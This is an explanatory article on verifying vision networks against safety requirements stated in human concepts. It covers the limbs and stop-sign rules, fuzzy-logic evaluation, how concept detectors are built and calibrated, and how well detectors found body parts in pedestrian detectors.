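# Checking neural networks against human-stated requirements with concept detectors, and what the results are worth in a safety assessment

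## What it means to check a network against a requirement

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the program handles a collection of examples well. Nobody writes down the steps by which it recognises a pedestrian or a stop sign. But the people responsible for a car or a medical device state their safety requirements in words, and they need to know whether the trained network meets them. Concept analysis methods search the network's internal numbers for properties that people can name, such as "wheel", "red" or "arm", so that those properties can be checked. The field took shape around image recognition from about 2017, and most of its safety applications concern cameras in cars.

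### The gap between words and numbers

One such requirement is "heads and limbs belong to a person", which Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) wrote for pedestrian detection in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*. In this task, a network takes a camera image and returns a rectangle and a confidence score for each person it detects. The requirement matters for safety because people in traffic are often partly hidden. For example, a parked car may cover everything except a face. If the network registers the face internally but reports no person, its output fails to reflect information it had. *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (Schwalbe, 2022) uses the example of an assistant that can brake a car on its own. In such a car, missing a pedestrian endangers that person, and braking for one who isn't there endangers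 the traffic behind.

To check the requirement by computer, an engineer has to express it in quantities the computer can read. These could be the network's inputs, its outputs or the values it computes in between, but the engineer can't state the requirement directly in any of them.

The input is a grid of pixels, each a few numbers for colour and brightness, and no pixel value means "arm". An arm can be bare or sleeved, near or far, and anywhere in the picture. A formula over pixels that reliably picked out arms would itself be an arm detector, about as hard to write and to trust as the network being checked.

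The network's outputs have names that people understand, but there are usually only a few of them. Each additional class requires more labelling, so developers train a detector on "person" and perhaps some other road users, but not on the parts of a person. An engineer can therefore use the outputs to express the second half of the requirement, but not the first.

The remaining option is to look inside the network. A network computes in layers, each of which combines the numbers from the layer before it and passes its results on. A layer's results for a given input are called its activations. In the convolutional networks common in image recognition, the activations form a stack of coarse grids in which each cell corresponds to a patch of the image. Training determines how the activations depend on the input, but nobody labels what they represent. An engineer cannot simply name the units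 one by one either, because, as Schwalbe points out, a single unit typically helps encode several pieces of information.

The same gap appears with traffic signs. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) uses the requirements that anything red and octagonal is a stop sign and that anything not octagonal is not a stop sign. A standard classifier has an output for "stop sign" but none for "red" or "octagonal". Suppose someone alters an image slightly so that the network no longer detects an octagon but still outputs "stop sign". The network has broken the second requirement, but a check of its final output would find nothing wrong.

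### Concepts and the detectors that read them

In this literature, a concept is a property that has a name in ordinary language and that people can recognise in an example. It may be a whole scene, an object, part of an object, or an attribute such as texture, material or colour. Schwalbe's review of the field, *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), describes concept analysis as investigating whether a layer's activations represent a concept, how well, and in what form.

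The usual tool is a concept detector, a small model that takes a layer's activations and returns a score for the presence of one concept. Write $a(x)$ for the activations that the layer produces for an input $x$. A common detector for a concept $c$ then computes

$$d_c(x) = \sigma(w_c \cdot a(x) + b_c)$$

where $w_c$ is a list of weights, $b_c$ is a single number, and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any value into the range from 0 to 1. To build a detector for "arm", a researcher collects images with and without arms, runs them through the network, and fits $w_c$ and $b_c$ so that the score comes out near 1 where there is an arm and near 0 where there is none. The network's own parameters stay fixed. On a convolutional layer the same small calculation can run at every cell of the grid, and the result is a rough map of where in the image the arm lies.

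The detector is deliberately simple because a large model trained on the activations might learn to recognise arms by itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network. Schwalbe also argues that an assessment method should not add complexity that could itself produce wrong results.

Once there are detectors for heads, arms and legs, a computer can evaluate the requirement. Wherever one of these detectors responds, the network's own output should report a person close by. The detectors also add a new source of error, so every result in this field depends on how good they are. When the check fails, the network may have missed a person, or the detector may have responded to a branch as if it were an arm. Dankworth and colleagues make a similar point about their stop-sign property, which comes out false if the "stop sign" output is wrong or if the network wrongly registers "red"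 on a sign that has turned grey.

Researchers can attach concept detectors to a finished network (the post-hoc approach) or build and train the network around concepts from the start (the ante-hoc approach). According to *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026), ante-hoc concepts take part in the prediction, while post-hoc concepts serve to analyse an existing model. The best-known ante-hoc design is the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a list of named concepts and then bases its decision on that list.

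A detector attached after training leaves the network unchanged, so the engineer examines the same network that will run in the car. It also needs few labelled examples, and engineers can add more detectors as new requirements come up. Dankworth and colleagues regard this last point as decisive, since developers may not know all the necessary concepts at training time, either because the specification has gaps or because the network later moves to a new setting. However, the network's decision does not pass through an attached detector. A good "arm" detector shows that the layer contains information about arms, but not whether the network uses that information to find people. A bottleneck model is designed to settle that question, but developers must choose the concepts in advance and label them throughout the training data.

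### Verification and validation

Safety engineers distinguish verification, which establishes whether a system meets its stated requirements, from validation, which establishes whether those requirements are the right ones and whether any are missing. *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) repeats a standard systems engineering definition of verification as "assuring that the system is built right" and of validation as "assuring that the right system is built".

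A network can satisfy a requirement and still make mistakes. A detector that complied perfectly with the limbs requirement would report a person for every shop-window mannequin. Schwalbe mentions the plausible requirement that persons do not fly, but also notes that protesters sometimes hang from bridges. A network that an engineer had verified against a strict form of that requirement might overlook them, and verification could not reveal the mistake because it lies in the requirement itself. This is why many requirements about the visible world contain the word "usually".

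Machine-learning developers use "validation" in a different sense. They set aside part of their data, the validation set, and use it to choose between versions of a model and to adjust its settings. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the set's purpose as a rough simulation of deployment on samples the model has not yet seen, and notes that the set usually comes from the same domain as the training data. A high validation score in this sense does not show whether the requirements set for the model are the right ones. Practitioners interviewed for the V-model study described a third usage. They said that in data-driven organisations, system validation means measuring whether a machine-learning project affects the organisation's key figures, typically by trying two variants on live users.

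The meaning of "verification" also varies. Some computer scientists reserve the word for mathematical proof, while safety engineers use it for any method of establishing that a requirement holds. Schwalbe and colleagues use it in the safety engineers' sense in their title. They evaluated the limbs rule on images, without a mathematical proof, and exposed a substantial share of detection errors.

### What inspection, testing and proof can establish

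An engineer can verify a network, in the broad sense of the word, by inspection, testing or formal verification, and each method produces a different kind of evidence.

In inspection, a person examines what the network has learned, for instance by reading a set of simple rules that imitates its decisions. This can reveal faults that nobody had thought to look for. Schwalbe gives the example of a pedestrian detector that responds to body parts but ignores their number and how they connect, so it might draw a single rectangle around two people. Someone reading the rules would notice that they allow a person to have four legs. But inspection gives no guarantee about any particular image, because the reader is judging a simplified picture of the network by eye.

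Testing evaluates the requirement on a finite set of inputs. One violation shows that the requirement does not always hold, and counting violations lets engineers compare networks. The value of finding no violations depends on assumptions about the untested inputs. With conventional software, testers group similar inputs, try a few from each group, and assume that the program treats the rest alike. Schwalbe lists the conditions behind this practice, including that the program does not behave chaotically, that the testers know what influences its output, and that they can describe the range of inputs well enough to cover it. All of these conditions are hard to meet for neural networks. A change to an image too small for a person to notice can reverse the output, and a network may rely on patterns in the data that no tester would think to vary.

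Formal verification removes the dependence on samples. It is a mathematical proof that the requirement holds for every input in a stated region. A typical region is the set of all images that differ from a given photograph $x$ by no more than a small amount $\epsilon$ in any pixel, and the statement to prove has the form

$$\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \text{ the requirement holds at } x'.$$

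The double bars stand for the largest change to any single pixel value. Such a proof covers far more images than anyone could test, including all the imperceptible changes within the bound. It does not cover the full range of real street scenes, which form a small, irregular part of the space of possible images, most of which are noise. Schwalbe observes that nobody has yet specified that part. Proofs therefore concern regions that mathematicians can describe, which are seldom the ones safety engineers care about most. If the requirement mentions arms, the proof is about whatever the arm detector responds to, and it cannot show that the detector responds to arms.

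These results become useful in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by documented evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey written largely by researchers at German car makers, suppliers and institutes, concludes that such an argument will often have to combine several methods, since most methods address one weakness.

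### The proposal behind the approach

The idea of using human concepts to state safety requirements for cars goes back to a six-page doctoral proposal, Schwalbe and Schmid's *Concept Enforcement and Modularization for the ISO 26262 Safety Case* (2019). They observed that car makers need requirements they can verify formally, but that deep networks give them very little to write such requirements about. They proposed to identify human concepts among a network's intermediate outputs, or to force the network to produce them. They expected that engineers could then phrase requirements in these concepts, and that the network would divide into smaller parts that are easier to assess.

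Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, turned this into two procedures. They reasoned that formal verification requires a formal language, and that concepts inside the network can supply its words. In one procedure, "concept enforcement", an engineer chooses concepts and relations that matter for the task, for example those that a generator of synthetic street scenes already uses. The engineer then uses them to define a formal language and writes rules in it, such as "a head usually belongs to a pedestrian". A solver, a program that searches for proofs and counterexamples, checks whether the network follows the rules. If the network breaks one, the engineer retrains the network using the counterexamples and a training objective that penalises violations.

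In "modularisation", the engineer finds out which concepts the network already represents, deletes weak connections, and splits the network into smaller parts where its intermediate values correspond to those concepts. One part might describe the surroundings and another plan the car's path. Each part has an interface that a person can read. Schwalbe and Schels considered this necessary because, by an estimate they took from earlier work, the effort of arguing for a network's safety grows exponentially with its size.

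Their experiment covered only a small part of the programme. They trained a network to classify 15 kinds of German traffic sign with 98.2 percent accuracy, then looked for the digits on the speed-limit signs, which the network had no outputs for. The detector read a window of three by four cells in the third convolutional layer. The window had to cover the whole digit because the lower half of a 3 looks like the lower half of a 5. They scored each detector by intersection over union, which is the area where the detected and true positions overlap divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. For the digit 3, their best variant averaged 0.473 over ten runs. The same variant without a preliminary round of training on balanced examples reached 0.094.

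So the network held information about digits, and how much of it a detector recovered depended heavily on how the researchers trained the detector. They did not verify any rules, enforce any concepts or split any networks. They expected that enforcing concepts would not harm accuracy, based on other people's results with related training methods.

Schwalbe's thesis, defended at the University of Bamberg in October 2022, applied the idea to pedestrian detection and to object detectors of realistic size. She put less emphasis on enforcing requirements and concentrated on attaching concept detectors to networks that were already trained. She kept modularisation mainly as a way to replace the later part of a network with readable rules for inspection. Her central hypothesis was that concept analysis can contribute substantially to a safety argument, though she acknowledged that further gaps in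 the evidence remain.

Each step in this work relies on the one before. An engineer first writes the requirement as a rule over concepts, then builds the detectors that the rule needs and checks that each one detects the concept it is named after. This check has to come before the remaining steps, which are inspecting what the network has learned, testing the rule on data or monitoring it in operation, searching for inputs that break it, and trying to prove that none exist in a given region. Some developers instead build the model from concepts, and others have applied concept detectors to large language models, which work on text instead of images. Finally, an assessor has to decide how much this evidence supports.

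## Writing the requirement as a rule over concepts

A safety requirement usually starts from a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her too and stopped with her underneath. It then began to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. As Koopman recounts in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), a side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected the legs after the collision but neither classified nor tracked them.

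The requirement that heads and limbs belong to a person addresses this kind of hazard. In this case, the rule is that if a leg is visible, the network must report a person close by.

The same crash suggests a rule about the car's behaviour. Before the collision, the pedestrian took 2.6 seconds to cross the taxi's lane. Meanwhile, the taxi sped up from about 9 to about 22 km/h because its software predicted that she would be clear in time. Koopman considers this inconsistent with a California traffic rule that requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action as necessary for the pedestrian's safety. The phrase "as necessary" is hard to put into a formula, but a formula can easily express the rule "if a pedestrian is in the crosswalk ahead, the car must not accelerate".

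Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *RBT4DNN*, derived a similar rule from a Virginia law against following another vehicle too closely. Under this rule, the network shall not accelerate if a vehicle is in front of it, in the same lane and within 10 metres. The rule covers only part of the law, which drivers apply by keeping a gap of two, three or four seconds. Its condition is stricter than the law's, because they took 10 metres to be closer than any permitted gap, and its consequence is looser, because it forbids accelerating but does not require braking. Breaking the rule should therefore mean breaking the law, but a network that follows the rule may still be driving unlawfully.

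However, that reasoning depends on speed. A car covers 10 metres in two seconds at 18 km/h, so in slower traffic a driver can be within 10 metres of the car ahead and still keep a two-second gap. The rule would flag this lawful driving, so an engineer would need to add a minimum speed to the condition.

### Kinds of requirement

Some requirements about concepts don't have this if-then form. Schwalbe separates requirements on how a network encodes information from requirements on how it reasons with that information.

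The most basic requirement on encoding is that the network must represent a concept that matters for the task. By her definition, a concept matters if changing it alone can change the correct answer and the link between the two is causal. Eyes matter for pedestrian detection, as the face above a parked car shows. A network whose activations contain no information about faces cannot respond to a face above the car.

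Other concepts must not affect whether the network detects a person. Pedestrians in cities often wait near street lights, so a network trained on such scenes may treat a street light as evidence of a person and miss people at crossings without one. A person's distance from the camera should not change how the network encodes "leg" either, at least within the range where the detector has to work.

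Another requirement is that the network encode related concepts similarly. In Schwalbe's example, "arm" should be closer to "leg" than to "eye", because arms and legs, unlike eyes, can reach out and suddenly enlarge the space a person occupies. If the network places all three equally far apart, it may not have encoded this difference. This requirement is less closely tied to safety than the others, since a network could detect every pedestrian while arranging its concepts differently.

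The requirements on reasoning include rules that certain concepts imply an output, such as the limbs rule, and rules that an output must never occur in a stated condition, such as accelerating towards a nearby car. Given the detectors and the network's output, an engineer can evaluate both kinds on a single input. The requirements on encoding need different checks. A researcher can check whether the network represents a concept by testing a detector on labelled images, whether a concept makes no difference by comparing pairs or groups of images, and whether the network encodes two concepts alike by comparing the weights of their detectors.

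### The limbs rule in symbols

To evaluate a rule by computer, an engineer writes it with predicates, which are functions that return a truth value. Schwalbe and colleagues wrote the limbs rule for a single pixel position $p$:

$$\text{IsBodyPart}(p) \rightarrow \text{IsPartOfAPerson}(p)$$

The arrow means "implies". The condition holds if any of the body-part detectors responds at $p$. They used five parts, so with $\lor$ for "or",

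$$\text{IsBodyPart}(p) = \text{eye}(p) \lor \text{arm}(p) \lor \text{wrist}(p) \lor \text{leg}(p) \lor \text{ankle}(p).$$

The consequence holds if there is some pixel $q$ near $p$ at which the network reports a person. With $\exists$ for "there is" and $\land$ for "and",

$$\text{IsPartOfAPerson}(p) = \exists q: \text{person}(q) \land \text{CloseBy}(p, q).$$

The body-part values come from the concept detectors. For the person values, the researchers filled each rectangle in the network's output with that rectangle's confidence score, which gives every pixel a value.

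CloseBy depends only on pixel positions and has two proposed versions. One is true inside a small window around $p$ and false outside it. The other fades with the distance $d$ between the pixels as $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. With $\sigma$ at 4 pixels, a person pixel 4 pixels away counts for 0.61. Some tolerance is useful because the concept maps are coarser than the image. After enlargement, the area marked "arm" can spill over the edge of the person's rectangle, and without tolerance the rule then fails along the border even though the network has made no mistake. Most of the experiments nevertheless required $p$ itself to lie in a person's rectangle, because the graded version took much more memory and improved the results only slightly.

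Under strict logic, a requirement on the whole image fails if the rule is broken at even one pixel. The researchers instead average the rule's truth value over all pixels, which is less strict but can hide a serious failure. If limbs cover one percent of an image and the network misses all of them, the average can still be about 0.99. They recommend averaging over only the region of interest where possible.

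### A general form, and what a violation means

Dankworth and colleagues showed that any logical formula over concepts and network outputs can take one common form, a list of implications that must all hold:

$$(c_1 \land c_2 \land \dots) \rightarrow (l_1 \lor l_2 \lor \dots)$$

Each $c$ is a concept and each $l$ is an output, and any of them may be negated. Under the rule, if all the concept conditions hold, at least one of the output conditions must hold.

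A standard result in logic is that any formula built from "and", "or" and "not" can be rewritten as clauses joined by "and", where each clause is a series of terms joined by "or". Each clause can then be written as an if-then rule by negating its concept terms together and moving them to the "if" side. For example, "not red, or not octagonal, or stop sign" means "if red and octagonal, then stop sign", because "not red, or not octagonal" means that red and octagonal are not both present.

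One rule in Dankworth and colleagues' set for German traffic signs is that the output is "stop sign" exactly when the sign is octagonal, red and carries the word STOP. Four implications express it:

- octagonal and red and STOP symbol → stop sign
- not octagonal → not stop sign
- not red → not stop sign
- no STOP symbol → not stop sign

The first implication gives a sufficient condition, since its concepts together require the output. The other three give necessary conditions, since the output may not appear without the concept. If the concept detectors are right, a network that breaks the sufficient condition has missed a stop sign, and the car may drive into a junction. A network that breaks a necessary condition has reported a stop sign without good grounds, and the car may brake unnecessarily. The rule needs implications in both directions to check for both errors.

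Under the limbs rule, a visible body part implies a person, so the rule can reveal missed pedestrians. Schwalbe and colleagues also wrote the converse, that a person should have a body part, to find rectangles with nobody in them. In the general form, the limbs rule splits into one implication for each body part. For example, "arm at $p$" implies a person at one or more of the pixels near $p$, so the right side is a disjunction over those pixels. The following-distance rule also fits this form, with three concepts on the left and "not accelerate" on the right.

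### Calculating with confidences

The symbols so far apply to statements that are either true or false, but detectors and networks return numbers between 0 and 1. One solution is to apply a threshold, often 0.5, and use ordinary Boolean logic. A score of 0.51 then counts as true, just as 0.99 does, while 0.49 counts as false. Fuzzy logic keeps the numbers and defines "and", "or" and "not" as arithmetic on them.

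"Not $a$" becomes $1-a$. For "and", the order and grouping of the terms must not matter, raising one term must never lower the result, combining any value with 1 must leave it unchanged, and the result must agree with Boolean logic for the values 0 and 1. All the continuous functions that meet these conditions can be built from three of them: the Łukasiewicz, Gödel and product functions.

| Logic | $a$ and $b$ | $a$ or $b$ | not $a$, or $b$ | Residuated implication |
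|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | $\max(0, a+b-1)$ | $\min(1, a+b)$ | $\min(1, 1-a+b)$ | $\min(1, 1-a+b)$ |
| Gödel | $\min(a, b)$ | $\max(a, b)$ | $\max(1-a, b)$ | 1 if $a \le b$, otherwise $b$ |
| Product | $ab$ | $a+b-ab$ | $1-a+ab$ | 1 if $a \le b$, otherwise $b/a$ |

Suppose the body-part value at a pixel is 0.9 and the person value is 0.3. In Boolean logic "$a$ implies $b$" means the same as "not $a$, or $b$", and the fourth column of the table applies that reading:

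- Łukasiewicz: $1 - 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.4$
- Gödel: $\max(0.1, 0.3) = 0.3$
- Product: $1 - 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.37$
- Boolean with a threshold of 0.5: the condition is true and the consequence false, so the rule is false

All three fuzzy values are low, as they should be when the network registers a limb but hardly reports a person. If the two confidences were accurate probabilities, the probability that the rule holds would be between 0.3 and 0.4, depending on how often body parts and persons occur together, and would be 0.37 if they occurred independently. Gödel logic gives the lower bound of this range, so it is the most cautious of the three.

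The choice of logic matters more for "or". If all five body-part detectors return 0.2 at some pixel, the combined value is 0.2 in Gödel logic, 0.67 in product logic and 1 in Łukasiewicz logic, which adds the five values and so treats a body part as certainly present.

The last column of the table uses another definition of implication, the residuated implication, which is the largest value $c$ for which "$a$ and $c$" does not exceed $b$. For 0.9 and 0.3, it gives almost the same results as "not $a$, or $b$". It is less reliable at pixels that show neither a limb nor a person, such as sky, where both values are small and essentially noise. With 0.02 for body part and 0.01 for person, Gödel's residuated implication gives 0.01, which indicates a severe violation, but swapping the two values gives 1. The "not $a$, or $b$" form gives 0.98 for the original pair and 0.99 for the reversed one. Product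 logic has the same problem to a lesser degree, with a residuated value of 0.5 for the original pair, while in Łukasiewicz logic the two definitions coincide. Schwalbe and colleagues found that residuated implication produced many false alarms at small values, even after setting concept values below 0.005 to zero. They used "not $a$, or $b$" in their main experiments.

Fuzzy values also complicate the general form, because two formulas that are equivalent in Boolean logic can have different fuzzy values. Suppose the output "stop sign" has a confidence of 0.5, and "red" and "octagonal" have 0.2 each. In product logic, the single rule "stop sign implies red and octagonal" comes to 0.52, but the same rule split into two implications joined by "and" comes to 0.36. In Gödel logic, both versions come to 0.5. An engineer who compares scores between networks therefore has to use the same logic and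 exactly the same formula for each network.

These calculations assume that higher confidence means stronger evidence, and that 0.9 from the arm detector means about the same as 0.9 from the network's person output. Both assumptions depend on how well the detector and the network are calibrated. Fuzzy connectives also have the practical advantage of changing smoothly almost everywhere, so the standard methods for finding inputs that fool a network can also be used to search for inputs that break a rule.

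### Choosing the vocabulary

A rule is only as clear as the concepts in it. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) describes a grounding problem with defining "pedestrian" in terms of legs, a torso, arms and a head. Nobody can fully specify a pedestrian in terms of pixels, and the same is true of a leg, so the definition still relies on terms that can't be fully specified.

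A concept detector doesn't need a formal definition of "leg", because it learns the concept from labelled images. Those images determine what "leg" means in the rule, so whoever writes the labelling instructions decides whether a trouser leg or a prosthesis counts.

Even familiar words have to be defined. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from the dictionary definition of a pedestrian, "a person going on foot", which taken literally leaves out people in wheelchairs. It suggests rewriting the specification with "person" to reflect what the developers actually want. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019) instead defines a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither in a vehicle nor riding. This covers someone lying in the road, but not a child on the pavement who is about to run into it.

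Rahimi, Guo and colleagues proposed in a position paper that developers should specify such domain concepts explicitly. In their approach, a widely accepted benchmark is extracted for a hard-to-specify concept like "pedestrian", and developers compare their training data and model against it to find gaps.

Current practice is less systematic. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed practitioners who work on driving automation. These practitioners have difficulty specifying requirements in advance and often rely on scenarios and on the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. They also find it hard to specify rare cases, break requirements into smaller ones, and write specifications for data and its labels. In their survey, *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning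 Components in Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025) also caution that traditional approaches to safety requirements may not suit machine learning well.

Mozumder and colleagues use a more disciplined procedure, in which domain experts write each requirement in a fixed template, "if … then the component shall …", and build the condition from a glossary of agreed terms. In the driving example, the terms cover the presence, distance, direction and lane of other vehicles. People or programs then label the training images with these terms. For street scenes, one program uses a scene graph, a diagram whose nodes stand for cars and lanes and whose links stand for relations such as "is in". From these links, it can infer that another car is in the same lane as the car with the camera. The team wrote 23 requirements this way for four image collections. Automatic labelling saves a lot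 of work, but any mistake in the graph also becomes a mistake in what the term means.

Other requirements need a number that no expert can simply state, such as how much frost on the lens a vision system should tolerate. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) set such limits by measuring human performance in experiments. If a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the system's either.

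To choose the image changes, the researchers used CV-HAZOP, a checklist of what can go wrong between the light source and the vision algorithm. Of its 1,470 entries, they kept the 954 that can apply to a single image. They matched these with 50 image transformations from existing software and ended up with eight, including frost, blur, brightness and noise. About 2,000 participants then tried to recognise cars in the changed images. The researchers measured the size of each change on a scale where 0 means people see no loss of quality. For frost, the resulting limits were 0.84 for keeping recognition correct and 0.91 for keeping the answer the same.

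The correctness requirement is that accuracy on images altered within the limit must be no lower than on the originals. This comparison is easy to check, but a system that recognises few cars in clear weather can pass by recognising equally few in frost. A separate requirement is therefore needed for accuracy on the original images.

### Errors in the rules themselves

A common error is to write "always" where the requirement says "usually". The limbs requirement in Schwalbe and colleagues' paper reads "Limbs usually belong to a person", but the formula has no symbol for "usually". Fuzzy values do not express it either, because a value of 0.4 measures how far the rule holds at one pixel, not how often it has exceptions. An engineer can write known exceptions into the rule, as Schwalbe does with "eyes usually imply either presence of a person or of an animal". This only works if the network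 has an output for animals or the engineer adds a detector for them. To allow for unlisted exceptions, the engineer has to tolerate some share of violations, which can include genuine misses that then go unnoticed.

Schwalbe and colleagues warn that anatomical assumptions in such rules could lead to unfair safety guarantees. Their rule relies on five body parts, so its condition applies in fewer places for a person without legs, or for one in a wheelchair with a blanket over the knees. A network could miss such people more often than others without breaking the rule more often. The converse rule, that a person should have a body part, can even count a correct detection of such a person as an error.

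A missing concept can make a rule wrong for ordinary cases. In the traffic-sign rules of Dankworth and colleagues, the output is "no entry" exactly when the sign is a circle in white and red. The same rules describe the signs for 30, 50 and 120 km/h as white and red circles with a number. A network that correctly recognises a 30 km/h sign and its shape and colours therefore breaks the no-entry rule. The rule needs a concept that separates the signs, such as the white bar or the absence of a number.

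Rules can also contradict one another. The same researchers' list for handwritten digits includes the rules that an eight has a crossing, and that a crossing means a four or a seven. If both apply, the network breaks one of them whenever it answers "eight". Another rule adds eight to the permitted digits, but the list still contains the narrower version. A program can find such conflicts before anyone runs the network, since they follow from the formulas alone.

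The most dangerous error is a rule that the network can satisfy while the hazard remains. The following-distance rule forbids accelerating, so a car that rolls into the one ahead at constant speed complies with it. The limbs rule has a similar gap in crowds. If a child stands in front of an adult and the network reports only the adult, the child's arm lies inside the adult's rectangle, so the rule holds at every pixel even though the network missed the child. Closing this gap would require a rule that assigns each limb to a particular person, which takes more than a detector for "arm".

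In the San Francisco crash, a network that obeyed the limbs rule would have reported a person beside the taxi. That might not have been enough, because another part of the software had already classified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi began to move again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Addressing the hazard therefore also requires a rule on the car's motion, for example that the car must not move off while a leg is visible beside or beneath it.

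## Building a concept detector and checking that it detects the concept

Checking the rule that a car must not move off while a leg is visible beside it requires a reliable detector for "leg". Researchers have built such detectors in much the same way since 2018. In 2017, a method called Network Dissection had matched concepts to single channels, the grids of numbers that make up a convolutional layer's activations. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) pointed out in *Net2Vec* that a layer usually has far fewer channels than the number of concepts the network may need, so it must represent at least some concepts through combinations of channels.

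They tested this on AlexNet, an early image classifier, using over 60,000 images labelled with 1,197 concepts. For each concept, they compared the best single channel with a weighted combination of all the channels in a layer. On average, the combination was better at marking where the concept appeared and at deciding whether the image contained it, and for some colours it was up to four times as good. In the last convolutional layer, performance peaked at 8 channels for marking object parts and at 16 for marking whole objects.

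Kim and colleagues published a closely related method in the same year and called the detector's list of weights a concept activation vector. Their detector classifies whole images, whereas Net2Vec can also locate a concept within an image. Schwalbe chose Net2Vec for her safety work and changed its preprocessing and training to handle large object detectors, high-resolution images and small parts such as eyes.

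### The construction

An engineer trains a detector for "leg" the same way as the one for "arm", using labelled images and the activations of one layer of the unchanged network. If the detector has to show where the leg is, someone must also mark the leg's pixels in each image.

In a convolutional layer with $C$ channels, each cell $p$ of the grid holds a list $a_p$ of $C$ numbers. Net2Vec applies the detector formula $d_c(p) = \sigma(w_c \cdot a_p + b_c)$ to each cell separately, with the same $w_c$ and $b_c$ throughout. Engineers call this a 1×1 convolution because it processes one cell at a time. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, note that such a detector typically has no more than 500 weights, while a single image on a 16 by 16 grid supplies 256 training examples, one per cell. Neighbouring cells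 resemble each other, so these examples are less informative than 256 separate images, but they explain why a few dozen images can be enough. If the engineer only needs to know whether the concept is present, not where it is, they can average each channel over the grid and apply the weights to the averages.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the binary cross-entropy, which for one cell is

$$-y \log d_c(p) - (1-y)\log(1 - d_c(p))$$

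where $y$ is 1 if the label marks the concept there and 0 if it does not. The penalty grows steeply when the detector is confident and wrong.

Each cell's activations are a point in a space with $C$ dimensions, and the points where $w_c \cdot a + b_c = 0$ form a hyperplane, a flat surface that divides the space in two. The detector classifies points on one side as "leg" and points on the other as "no leg". The weight vector $w_c$ is perpendicular to the hyperplane and points toward the "leg" side.

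Suppose a layer has only two channels, with weights 2 and −1 and $b_c = -1$. A cell with activations 1.5 and 0.5 gets $3 - 0.5 - 1 = 1.5$, which $\sigma$ turns into a confidence of 0.82. If the engineer doubles both weights and $b_c$, the dividing surface doesn't move, but the confidence rises to 0.95. A detector can therefore classify cells correctly as "leg" and still give the wrong confidence, because the position of the surface determines the classification and the length of the weight vector determines the confidence.

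The half-space also has no outer edge, so a point far beyond all the training examples on the "leg" side gets a confidence close to 1, even if the network never produced anything like it during training.

Next, the engineer sets a threshold. Accepting confidences above $t$ means requiring $w_c \cdot a + b_c > \ln(t/(1-t))$, so lowering $t$ shifts the surface and enlarges the "leg" half. The choice depends on the consequences of each error. Under the limbs rule, a false "leg" can raise a false alarm. A missed leg makes the rule's condition false, so the rule holds whether or not the network reported the person.

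The next check is calibration, because fuzzy rules compute with the detector's confidences. If a leg detector is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the cells to which it gives 0.8 show a leg. Training on few examples can ruin calibration. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) gave every channel a separate weight in every cell and trained each detector on 50 images that showed the concept and 50 that did not. The detectors had far more weights than training images, and they separated those images perfectly for all 148 concepts tested. Once the images are perfectly separated, lengthening the weight vector always reduces the training loss further, so training pushes the confidences towards 0 and 1 however reliable the detector is.

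Finally, the engineer tests the detector on images that were not used to train it or to choose its layer and threshold. The meaning of the result depends on how many of the test images show the concept. The detectors of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues averaged 81 percent accuracy on sets in which half the images showed the concept. If a detector is right 81 percent of the time both on images with the concept and on images without it, and only one image in a hundred shows the concept, about 4 percent of its positive answers are correct.

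### How well detectors found body parts

Schwalbe and colleagues built detectors for the five body parts in the limbs rule on two networks that find people in photographs, Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1. EfficientDet D1 is about a third the size of Mask R-CNN. They used images from MS COCO, which has no outlines of arms or legs but has marks for people's joints. They drew labels from these marks, using a filled disc for an eye, wrist or ankle and a line through the joints for an arm or leg. The line's width was 5 percent of the person's estimated height. They counted a joint as absent if the annotators had marked it as hidden.

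The table shows the overlap (intersection over union) between detected and labelled areas at the threshold that worked best on validation images and at a threshold of 0.5.

| Body part | Mask R-CNN, best threshold | Mask R-CNN, 0.5 | EfficientDet D1, best threshold | EfficientDet D1, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.436 | 0.424 | 0.340 | 0.296 |
| Arm | 0.330 | 0.254 | 0.305 | 0.242 |
| Leg | 0.326 | 0.264 | 0.310 | 0.246 |
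| Ankle | 0.210 | 0.132 | 0.142 | 0.059 |
| Wrist | 0.184 | 0.119 | 0.150 | 0.069 |

If the detected and labelled areas are equally large, an overlap of 0.436 means that 61 percent of the detected pixels are correct, and an overlap of 0.184 means that 31 percent are. The networks' own "person" outputs reached overlaps of 0.810 and 0.684, so the detectors look much less accurate than the outputs they are supposed to check. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern in explanations of scene classifiers. One explanation of "bathroom" used "toilet", "shower" and three other concepts, all of them harder to learn than "bathroom" itself.

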